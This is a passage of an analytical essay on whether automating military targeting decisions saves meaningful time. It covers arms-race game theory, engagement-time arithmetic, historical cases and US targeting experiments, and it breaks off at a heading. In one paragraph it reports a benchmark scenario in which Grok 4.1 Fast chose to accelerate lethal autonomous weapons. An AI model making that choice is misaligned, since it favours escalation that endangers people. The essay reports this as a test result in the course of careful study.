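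Missile defence suits machines for other reasons besides the shortage of time. Radar measures the missile's course and speed, an object diving at a warship at twice the speed of sound is almost certainly hostile, and the result of an attempted interception is clear within seconds. A campaign planner may have days to think, but has to guess what the enemy intends and may wait weeks to learn whether the plan worked.

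Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, extends the argument for machine decisions to planning. He imagines software that divides the battlefield into cells of space and time, scores the balance of forces in each, and looks for the moves that do the most damage for the smallest losses. It could practise against itself millions of times. Husain is surely right that no human commander could work through thousands of changing scores. But self-play teaches a program to win under the simulator's rules. If the simulator underestimates how long a surrounded brigade will hold out, the program will learn plans that depend on that mistake.

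Husain's own evidence comes partly from SparkCognition. He reports that its software outperformed people at deciding when to abort a take-off and did well in simulations of air defence by several aircraft. Both tasks resemble missile defence much more than campaign planning.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argued that the extension is impossible in principle. They held that command requires abduction, or inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence, while machine learning offers only induction from past examples. Later evidence counts against this argument. The Cipher Brief cites Anthropic's report that its Claude model found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used software, many of which had survived decades of expert review. Finding them requires guesses about how unfamiliar code might fail. Command differs in practice because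 nobody can test a plan by running the war, as a program can test a guess about software by running the code.

Some writers accept machine-led fighting, but not at the level of strategy. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* says it may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, but argues that an AI general making strategy would raise moral problems that data cannot fully measure.

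### Copies, swarms and rivals

Copying software removes the shortage of decision-makers, but every copy has the same faults. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool a thousand running the same software, whereas a thousand pilots would not all make the same mistake. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, warns that poisoned data, adversarial inputs and electronic warfare can turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a vulnerability.

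Simultaneous attacks can overwhelm a defender who could stop the same weapons one at a time. A ship that needs ten seconds to deal with each incoming drone can stop ten that arrive a minute apart, but only three if all ten appear at once, thirty seconds away. However, people can plan a simultaneous attack days in advance, as Ukraine did for Operation Spiderweb. Machines have the clearer advantage once the defender has reacted and the attackers must coordinate again within seconds. That advantage shrinks if the defender's machines are equally fast, as in the second destroyer scene.

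As evidence about rivals, Husain lists ten foreign developments from around 2020 under a heading that the future is autonomous. Most of them show the spread of drones rather than of autonomy. Husain himself notes that pilots in Turkey may have flown the TB2 drones that Azerbaijan used against Armenia. The evidence has since become stronger. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, from September 2026, reports that both sides in Ukraine are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors with autonomous AI.

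Each side also points to the other. Chinese planners studied American programmes closely and feared a "technological surprise attack", according to Kania. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It mainly wants to get new software to troops faster, for example by deploying the latest models within 30 days of release, and an army could do that while still having a person approve every strike.

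### Is the race a dilemma?

A race is a true dilemma only if both sides would prefer that both stayed slower. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to automate decisions to fire or keep people in every one. The numbers are invented to show the structure, and higher is better.

| | B keeps people in each decision | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in each decision** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
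| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by automating whether B keeps people in its decisions (4 rather than 3) or automates (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both automate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping people in their decisions. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents lethal autonomous weapons as one, with a defence minister choosing whether to limit or accelerate them. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate them and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them.

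The result holds only if mutual automation is worse than mutual restraint, which *On Hyperwar* does not argue. That may be false for missile defence, since two fleets may both be safer if both can shoot down missiles. If Kendall is right that machines will come to judge better than people, it may be false for other weapons too. The dilemma is more plausible for attacking systems, where both sides risk mistaken strikes and escalation between machines that react to each other.

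Rivalry alone does not produce the loss either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. If ψ is 1 and automation raises capability from 1 to 2, a state that automates alone scores 2 − 1 = 1 and its rival scores 1 − 2 = −1, so both want to automate. If both do, each scores 0, the same as if neither had, so the race leaves neither worse off. Something else has to make the race harmful, and in that paper it is the neglect of safety.

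Two changes to the first table would weaken the pressure to automate. A might gain less than it hopes from automating alone, because B can deceive the machines or because the machines strike the wrong targets. A might also lose less from being the slower side, because its forces are dispersed or well protected and can survive a first attack. The payoffs stay at 3 when both sides keep people in their decisions and at 1 when both automate.

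| Situation | Payoff for automating alone | Payoff for being the only one not to | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 4 | 0 | Automate, whatever B does |
| Automation brings less | 2 | 0 | Do the same as B |
| The slower side can survive | 4 | 2 | Do the opposite of B |
| Both changes | 2 | 2 | Keep people, whatever B does |

Only the two changes together remove the pressure completely. If the only change is that automation brings less, the states face what *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, calls a trust dilemma. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If p is that probability, holding back is worth 3p and automating is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is worth more when p is above one half. Real rivals are rarely so evenly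 matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), also about superintelligence, points out that a leader has room to pause, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Inspections can help with a trust dilemma because they reassure each side that the other has not automated. They do not change the payoffs, so in the original table A would automate even if it knew that B had not. An agreement would also need a penalty, and with these payoffs, any penalty that lowers an automating state's payoff by more than 1 would be enough.

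Both remedies require someone to detect automation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors once used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable test exists for AI. Whether a drone like the Altius waits for its operator's approval can depend on a procedure, which an inspector cannot measure. Inspectors might learn more by reading the targeting software, but a rival could also learn how to fool the weapon, so few states would agree to such an inspection.

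## How much time does a faster decision save?

The pressure to automate depends on how much time automation saves, and that depends on how long everything else takes. An officer who decides in one second still has to wait for the shell to land. The time from a target's appearance to a weapon's arrival is a sum:

T = sensing + deciding + communicating + moving or launching + weapon flight

Suppose software makes part of this sum s times faster, and that part used to take up a fraction p of the total. The whole engagement then becomes faster by a factor of

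1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. The term 1 − p is the share of the time that the software does not speed up, so even if s were infinite, the engagement could not become more than 1/(1 − p) times faster.

### A shell, a cruise missile and a ship

The US Army has reported cutting the time before firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in its own experiments, so s is 60. For a shell that flies for one minute, the total time falls from 21 minutes to 80 seconds. In this case p is 20/21, or about 95%, and the engagement is about 16 times faster.

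A cruise missile flying 1,500 km at 880 km/h spends 102 minutes in the air. That distance is near the limit for the US Navy's Tomahawk, which *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1,000 miles (1,600 km). Cutting the decision from 20 minutes to 20 seconds reduces the total time from about 122 minutes to 103, a saving of 16%. Deciding instantly would save only another 20 seconds.

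A faster missile changes the result. In *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) proposed a weapon that would fly at eight times the speed of sound and cover 1,500 km in about ten minutes.

| Weapon | Flight time | Total with 20 minutes before firing | Total with 20 seconds before firing | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 1 minute | 21 minutes | 1 minute 20 seconds | 16 |
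| Hypersonic missile, 1,500 km | About 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes 20 seconds | 2.9 |
| Cruise missile, 1,500 km | 102 minutes | 122 minutes | 103 minutes | 1.2 |

Decision time matters most to a ship under attack. Suppose its radar first detects a missile 25 km away, closing at 850 metres per second, and the ship's interceptors fly as fast as the missile. The missile will hit in 29 seconds. If the crew takes 20 seconds to decide, the missile is 8 km away when the interceptor leaves, and the two meet 4 km from the ship. If the interceptor misses, the crew has less than five seconds left. If software decides in two seconds, the first interceptor meets the missile almost 12 km out, and the ship has time for a second shot.

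### The threshold

A strike can succeed only if its total time, T, is less than V, the time the target stays vulnerable. A faster decision therefore matters only when it brings T below V. Against a launcher that stays put for 15 minutes, the shell arrives in time only with the faster decision, and the cruise missile is too late either way. Against one that stays for two hours, the shell arrives in time either way, and the cruise missile's 16% saving is enough to turn a miss into a hit.

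Planners rarely know V in advance. Suppose targets stay for half an hour on average, and a target still in place is equally likely to leave in any given minute. A faster decision then raises the chance that the target is still there when the shell lands from about 50% to 96%. For the cruise missile, the chance nearly doubles, from 1.7% to 3.3%, but is still too low to be of much use.

Vick and colleagues state the condition slightly differently. Weapons must arrive before the targets "evade observation", so the window closes when the hunters lose track of the target, even if it left its original position long before. A force can therefore also meet the threshold by lengthening V, for example by using radar to follow a launcher as it moves, which may help more than a faster decision.

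### The Scud hunt

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from mobile launchers, which the American-led coalition tried to destroy. Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour, according to Rosenau (2001), in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*. After firing, they could be on the move in six minutes. Relaying a satellite warning to a command centre in Riyadh, then to a command aircraft and finally to a strike aircraft typically took at least thirty minutes, according to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*. When British special forces on the ground identified a target, 50 minutes or more passed before aircraft dropped bombs on it, Rosenau reports.

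On these figures, the warning alone took five times as long as the launcher stayed in place. Delay also enlarged the search area. A launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, which left an aircraft with 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. If the launcher kept moving at the same speed, the area would grow with the square of the delay, reaching about 700 square miles after half an hour.

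On 42 occasions, the crews of patrolling strike aircraft saw a launch themselves, so there was no delay in warning them. They found the target well enough to attack it in only eight of those cases, according to the official Gulf War Air Power Survey, as quoted on Frontline's *weapons* page. Some of the aircraft were far away, because a launch at night is visible over a long distance. But the survey attributed the failures mostly to the sensors, which could not distinguish a launcher from a tanker truck. If sensing fails, T has no upper limit, and speeding up communication or any other step cannot help.

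The coalition also struggled to learn what it had hit. Aircrews reported destroying around eighty launchers, and special forces claimed about twenty more. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any, and concluded that most or all of the reported kills were decoys, trucks or other objects. Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

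The hunt may still have hampered the Iraqis by keeping them on the move. They fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day afterwards. Rosenau doubts that the special forces caused the drop, because launches continued at about the same rate from the area where they operated (against Israel) as from the area they could not enter (against the Arab states). But aircraft patrolled both areas, so this comparison cannot show whether the air patrols reduced launches. Launches rose again in the war's last week, which suggests that the crews were adapting.

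### The bin Laden options

In 1998 and 1999 the Clinton administration considered killing Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, with Tomahawk cruise missiles fired into Afghanistan. According to *Staff Statement No. 6*, an interim account by the 9/11 Commission's investigators, ships had to reach their firing positions, then officials had to authorise the strike, crews had to prepare the missiles, and the missiles had to fly to their target. Officials worried that bin Laden would move in the hours this took. A strike in August 1998 had already hit its intended targets without killing any al-Qaeda leader.

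In December 1998, intelligence placed Osama bin Laden at a specific location in Kandahar. The president's advisers decided against recommending a strike, partly because nobody had seen him for a couple of hours, according to George Tenet, then CIA director. They also doubted the source and feared damaging a nearby mosque. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, later described the choice as weighing 50% confidence in the intelligence against perhaps 300 casualties. A faster decision would have meant acting on a more recent sighting, but the missiles would still have taken time to arrive, and the source would have been no more reliable.

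On two later occasions, the chance to strike lasted much longer than the missiles' flight time. Bin Laden apparently spent more than a week near a desert hunting camp in February 1999, and in May sources reported on his whereabouts over five nights. In February, the administration may well have missed its chance because it took time to deliberate. Intelligence had confirmed the main camp's location by the 9th, and he had apparently left by the 12th. The CIA's lead officer in the field still considered it a lost opportunity when investigators interviewed him.

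But officials had used that time to ask whether the reports were right and whether the missiles would kill visitors from the United Arab Emirates, an American ally. A top Emirati official denied that any senior figures were in Afghanistan, and evidence later showed that they had been. Processing the same reports faster would not have settled either question. Software could have helped if it had produced better evidence, which the advisers might have valued even if it had arrived slowly.

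In 2000 the military's planning turned partly to using the Predator drone to find and target al-Qaeda's leaders. A drone that watches a house for days lengthens V. If it also carries missiles, flight time drops to about that of the shell, and the decision again takes up most of the total time.

### Many targets at once

Engagement time describes what happens to one target. When a staff has many targets to deal with, faster processing can save far more time than Amdahl's law suggests, because it also shortens the queue. Suppose a staff can process 12 targets an hour and receives 10, arriving at random. It has capacity to spare, but targets sometimes arrive in clumps, and the staff cannot save up its idle minutes for them. If processing times also vary at random and the staff takes targets one at a time in order of arrival, the average time each target spends with the staff is

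W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

which is 1/(12 − 10) of an hour, or 30 minutes. Only five of those minutes are work, and the rest is waiting. Software that doubles capacity to 24 cuts W to 1/14 of an hour, or about 4 minutes. The staff works twice as fast, and the average delay falls by a factor of seven. If each target stays vulnerable for 20 minutes after reaching the staff, about half expire before the slower staff has finished with them, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the faster staff.

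This gain is easy to lose. If the same software helps sensors nominate 22 targets an hour, W goes back up to 30 minutes.

Even if targets keep arriving at ten an hour, another step may now be the slowest. Ten an hour is 240 a day. If the air force can fly only enough sorties to hit 200, the backlog of approved targets grows by forty a day, however fast the staff works. Buying more aircraft may move the bottleneck to repair crews or to the supply of bombs and missiles.

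Damage assessment can put targets back into the queue. Suppose the results of a quarter of all strikes, including repeat strikes, are unclear to analysts, so those targets return to the staff. Ten new targets an hour then become 13.3 cases an hour, which is more than the original staff could handle.

### Strike rates over Iran

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, ran into several of these limits. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

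Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* implies that the second day added only about 250. The first day's targets came from a long-standing list, so people had done much of the selection before the war. Park thinks commanders then held back because long-range missiles were scarce and cost around $3.5 million each.

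The pace picked up between the seventh and tenth days. By then American aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000. The pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Park adds that new targets were probably coming in more slowly, since each one had to go through identification, checking and attack planning. If so, the time needed for targeting decisions also still limited the pace, despite the software.

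The official totals show a similar slowdown. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, lists about 6,000 targets, or 460 a day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) lists more than 11,000, which means roughly 310 a day from day 14 to day 29. It also lists more than 11,000 combat flights, or about one target per flight, although ships' missiles hit some of the targets and some flights probably dropped nothing. Approving targets twice as fast would not have doubled the strike rate unless aircraft had flown more often or hit more targets per flight.

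Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) gives much lower averages for 2025, with about 75 targets a day in Israel's twelve-day war with Iran and just under 20 a day in the American campaign in Yemen. The forces, distances and aims differed too much for these rates to show how fast anyone was deciding. The same analysis has better evidence that target selection can limit the pace of strikes. It cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli air force had once run out of targets of military value after hitting 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") then identified targets much faster, and Israel struck an average of 478 a day in Gaza in the weeks after 7 October 2023. The software seems to have relieved a real shortage of targets, though a looser standard for what counted as a target would also have lengthened the list.

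Damage assessment remains uncertain. The Israeli military reported that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day. Iranian launches fell steeply after the first four days, which is better evidence for this claim than the pilots' reports were for the claims made in 1991. But Park notes that Iran may also have been saving missiles or struggling to pass orders after strikes on its leaders.

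### Running out of missiles

Over a longer period, missile stocks set the limit. The US military bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year for a decade and then fired more than 1,000 at Iran. John reports that it will not fully replace them until late 2030. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) puts the pre-war stock at more than 3,100 and the number the Navy fired in the first month at over 850. At that rate the stock would have lasted less than four months, or less than two if US forces had found and struck suitable targets twice as fast.

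This did not stop the campaign, because cheaper bombs were plentiful. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that enough munitions remained for any plausible scenario in the war with Iran. The greater concern was a future war with China. The cheaper bombs require aircraft to fly over enemy territory, so they are a poor substitute where air defences are still working.

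Interceptors are a tighter constraint, and missile defence is where machine speed is most useful. A ship whose software gives it time for a second shot still needs a second interceptor to fire. US forces reportedly fired 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, during the twelve-day war of 2025. After fighting with Iran resumed in 2026, about 250 remained, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Those would last about twenty days at the 2025 rate. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July 2026 because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

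### The cheapest delay to cut

Supporters of faster targeting can accept this arithmetic and still argue that decision delay is the only component software can cut cheaply. Shortening the flight means buying faster missiles or moving launchers closer to the enemy. Replacing munitions takes two to four years from contract to delivery, according to CSIS. By contrast, a force can copy software to every headquarters. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI tools can reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds, while people still decide what to shoot and when. If the software costs little, even a 16% time saving may be worth the money.

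This is a good argument, and it is stronger when staffs have a backlog or weapons are already close to their targets. Software can also shorten sensing. Vick and colleagues wanted software to filter out most false targets before a person looked, because high-resolution sensors needed so much human attention that they could cover only a small area. Such filtering might have helped in 1991, though Iraq's decoys were good enough to fool people.

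Further cuts save less time, however. Reducing the time before firing from 20 seconds to two would save 18 of the shell's 80 seconds and a negligible share of the cruise missile's 103 minutes. Cooper gave no timings for individual steps, so it is unclear how often a strike had been waiting for the processes he said AI had shortened. Some of the original 20 minutes may have been spent finding out who else was in the building.

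For long flights, a commander could also save time by launching on the first report, checking further while the missile flies, and then redirecting it or calling it off if necessary. The sum adds the steps as if each had to wait for the one before, but if they overlapped, twenty minutes of checking would add nothing to a 102-minute flight. This requires a missile that can receive commands in flight and a link that the enemy cannot jam, and it may waste a missile if the checks rule out the strike. It would not help the ship, whose crew has only 29 seconds in total.

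## What have US experiments in faster targeting measured?

The cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds comes from an experiment the US Army ran in the Arizona desert in 2020. It was part of a Pentagon plan, outlined the year before, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. Data usually reaches an operations centre on several separate systems, and analysts copy it by hand from one to another. Under the plan, the systems would exchange data automatically, so an Army battery could fire at something an Air Force jet had found. The Pentagon first called the plan Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). In 2023 it added "Combined" to reflect the role of allies, so the current name is CJADC2.

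CJADC2 is a concept to which the services contribute through separate efforts: the Army through Project Convergence, the Air Force through its Advanced Battle Management System and the Navy through Project Overmatch. The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told congressional auditors that few people still think this is realistic (GAO, *Defense Command and Control*, 2025). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced a "minimum viable" version in February 2024 (Demarest, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, 2024). The services were still running experiments under the CJADC2 name in 2026.

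### Project Convergence

The first Project Convergence experiment took place at Yuma Proving Ground in 2020. Each demonstration used two sensors, two weapons and two targets, according to *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020). In one planned test, satellites, a Gray Eagle drone and ground sensors would send data to a base in Washington state, which would pass it to howitzers in Arizona. A program called FIRESTORM recommended which weapon to use, and an operator reviewed and approved the recommendation.

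General John Murray, who ran Army Futures Command, had said beforehand that his teams would try to see and hit a target in under 20 seconds. That was impossible for the longest shots, at targets around 60 km away, because the shell would be in the air for a minute or more. The experiment's commander, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, described a narrower aim to C4ISRNet, which was to get information from the sensor to the weapon faster. The reported 20 seconds therefore probably ends before the weapon fires. Roque, who watched the event, wrote in *Lessons learned* (2020) that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its goal, though the chain of events was sometimes hard to follow. None of these reports gives the source of the 20-minute baseline or the number of attempts that took 20 seconds.

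Two Army strikes failed on the day reporters visited. In one, a shell landed accurately but did not explode, which has no bearing on the speed of targeting. In the other, a Gray Eagle lost its network connection while guiding a bomb dropped by a second drone. The second failure matters more because the 20-second time depended on the network.

The Army had built that network for the event, and Coffman said it was "not going to be sufficient to scale" (Lacdan, 2020, *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*). Linking ground units to aircraft was especially hard. The Army used small drones as relays, and crosswinds grounded aircraft on many days. Coffman also said that passing satellite data to the weapons had taken "weeks of hard coding". Once that work was done, the data moved in seconds, but a force that had to connect an unfamiliar sensor during a war might need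 to repeat some of the coding.

Lieutenant General James Richardson later gave a clearer baseline at an event recorded in CSIS's *Project Convergence*. He said that at the National Training Center in California, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force, an average of about 14 minutes passes between a soldier seeing the enemy and rounds landing. After the 2021 experiment, he said, the Army "got that down to seconds". He did not say how many seconds, or whether he was still measuring until rounds landed.

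The task was also harder at the training centre, where soldiers have to notice an enemy who is moving and trying to win, than in the 2021 experiment, which used seven prepared scenarios. The drop from 14 minutes to seconds therefore reflects both the software and the easier task. The Army could separate the two effects by timing units at the training centre with and without the new tools.

In 2024 Alex Miller, the Army chief of staff's technology adviser, claimed a "two orders of magnitude reduction at times" in the delay between a sensor and someone who could act on the target. A hundredfold cut would turn 20 minutes into 12 seconds. *Creating a 'kill web'* (Dickstein, 2024) reports that Miller and Coffman declined to give timings because they did not want to inform adversaries. That is a fair reason, but outsiders can't check the claim without timings, and "at times" could describe only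 the best few runs out of hundreds.

Vice Admiral Michael Boyle said at the same event that two or three services may fire at the same target if they lack a shared picture. Preventing this saves missiles even if decisions are no faster.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force has published more about its own series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams build tools for one part of an air battle manager's job, and the Air Force compares their results with those of people working unaided. It said the tools in DASH 1 made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. A 2026 follow-up, MASH, linked several tools together.

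| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole operation, including support such as refuelling and jamming | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, with 97% viable for the best tool |
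| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match forces to them and produce plans | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's estimate |

The DASH 2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the software was 400 times faster per plan, or 120 times faster at delivering a set of options. But Claude said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), states that the software's accuracy was on par with people's.

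Both statements can be true. If people and software each got 70% of their plans right, their accuracy would be equal and the software would still produce plans that failed. Neither account gives the staff's error rate in DASH 2, but it may well have been high, since fewer than half of the staff's plans in DASH 3 were viable. The tools also varied. One produced valid recommendations 70% of the time, and the official account says a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The two statements may also describe different measures. Software could score well on matching weapons to targets, for example, while the overall plan failed because of the sensor.

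Errors reduce the time saved, because someone has to find them. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to check a plan. Checking all ten of the AI's plans would take half an hour, whereas the staff can write three plans and have them checked in 25 minutes. The software may therefore save no time for a commander who wants to compare every option. It still saves a lot of time if the commander needs only one workable plan, because when 70% of the AI's plans are valid, the officer will find one in a little over four minutes on average.

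Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could check them all, so software would have to choose the few that a commander sees. That choice would determine much of the decision before the commander saw any options.

### How good was the 97%?

DASH 3 produced the strongest result for AI, because the best tool was both faster and more accurate than the staff. The official article, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid". It does not explain what made a plan viable, who judged the plans, how many they judged, or whether they knew which ones a machine had written. Knowing this could have made them more lenient or stricter.

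Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools. The Air Force did not name the companies, and Henley does not explain how they were chosen. The 97% is the best tool's score, and Henley gives no scores for the others. Picking the best result after the test tends to overstate the software's accuracy. If seven tools were all 85% accurate and judges marked 20 plans from each, the top tool would score about 95% by luck alone. Luck could not plausibly explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but another tool, or the same tool on another day, might do noticeably worse.

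In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said the staff also had several disadvantages. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the staff's normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff worked with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and put the written guidance into a form its software could use.

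Some of these handicaps would exist in a war, when officers would be tired, under pressure and facing unfamiliar problems. Ohlund's explanation was that people forgot details from the briefing while "the computer does not forget", which is an advantage when a plan depends on dozens of weapon ranges and success rates. An experienced staff on its own systems would probably beat 48%, but the experiment did not measure by how much. It would also have been useful to know how people did when they worked with the best tool, which is how the Air Force intends to use it.

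Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the process by only 8%. MASH addressed part of this problem by joining three functions into one workflow, with tools from different companies passing data to one another. Captain Adam Sochia, the battle manager who gave the estimate in the table, compared his team's output with its output a week earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026).

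The error rates in DASH 2 are also weak evidence of how often current software makes mistakes, because developers had two weeks to write the tools tested and AI has improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

### Twenty people for two thousand

The largest claimed saving in staff comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting software later used against Iran, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff.

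Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved with Maven, and watched one exercise. Her paper describes how those groups built the system but does not specify which measure of performance the corps had matched. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, so if the measure was targets processed per hour, the comparison could leave out work that an exercise does not require, such as dealing with contradictory reports from troops under fire. Some of the saving must also come from twenty years of improvements in computers and communications rather than from AI.

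The Army hopes to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The corps has been far slower in real operations. GAO reports that its targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and that officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day.

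US Central Command told the same auditors that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting tools from another series of experiments. This is better evidence than a demonstration on a range, because the command was using the tools in its own region. But the auditors relayed the figure without saying how many targets the command handled before or after, or how many people were involved. The Pentagon was convinced enough by Maven to make it a formal programme of record in 2026, according to CSET (2026).

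### What the auditors found

GAO was less impressed by the plan as a whole. It found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment in CJADC2 or measuring its progress, and that officials at several regional and specialised commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. Units that ran successful experiments had no good way to share what they had learned, so others risked solving the same problems again. Two years earlier, GAO had credited the Air Force with some progress in documenting its plans for the Advanced Battle Management System, but wanted further progress.

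Several of the obstacles have little to do with software speed. Officials said restrictions on classified data caused some of the longest delays in sharing. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but it cannot put them on the same network unless they also have one with each other. If an ally's battery is the only one in range, a program that recommends it in two seconds is no use until someone has permission to send the battery the target's location. The Pentagon accepted two of the audit's three recommendations and partly accepted the one about a framework, arguing that an existing management process could serve the same purpose once it matured.

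### An enemy that fights back

In the demonstrations at Yuma, the Army chose the sensors, the weapons and the targets. The DASH experiments were simulations in an office in downtown Las Vegas, where organisers simulated weather by announcing, for example, that an airfield had closed. A real enemy would jam the links, set out decoys and move once it suspected it had been seen. The 2021 Project Convergence examined how equipment performed on a degraded network, but Richardson did not say whether his "seconds" applied under those conditions.

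The Army's 2026 exercises were more demanding. They tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of radios, computers and software meant to replace the Army's separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. In May the 4th Infantry Division used it while under cyber and electromagnetic attack, according to DVIDS (2026). In July about 10,000 people took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, which ran for ten days in the Mojave Desert against a live opposing force and additional simulated enemy units.

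Soldiers there liked the real-time tracking of their own units and some of the AI applications, but they reported that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often (DefenseScoop, 2026, *‘Ready, but not done’*). Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). The officer in charge of the simulations hoped to have a fuller model of non-kinetic effects, such as jamming, by the next experiment (Borgeson, 2026, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*).

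These accounts describe the most realistic test so far, but they give no targeting times. The earlier experiments produced impressive times but had no opponent. The Army has nevertheless begun to expand the system. III Armored Corps was receiving it by September (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend it to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

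The published times also leave out legal review. Yuma is a firing range, so nobody there had to estimate how many residents a shell might kill. The Scarlet Dragon exercises do include narrowing a list of candidates to lawful targets, but Probasco gives no timing for that step. Probasco also gives no timing for damage assessment, although Maven can store the assessments. The shell fired at Yuma did not explode, and in combat someone would have had to notice that and order a second shot.

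No published result from these experiments shows that faster targeting made a force more likely to win. The National Training Center would be a good place to test this, because visiting brigades fight the same resident opponent. The Army could give the new tools to a randomly chosen half of the brigades and compare the two groups' losses and mission success rates. The opposing force should be free to adapt, since it might learn to deceive the faster brigades with decoys.

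### The part that got faster

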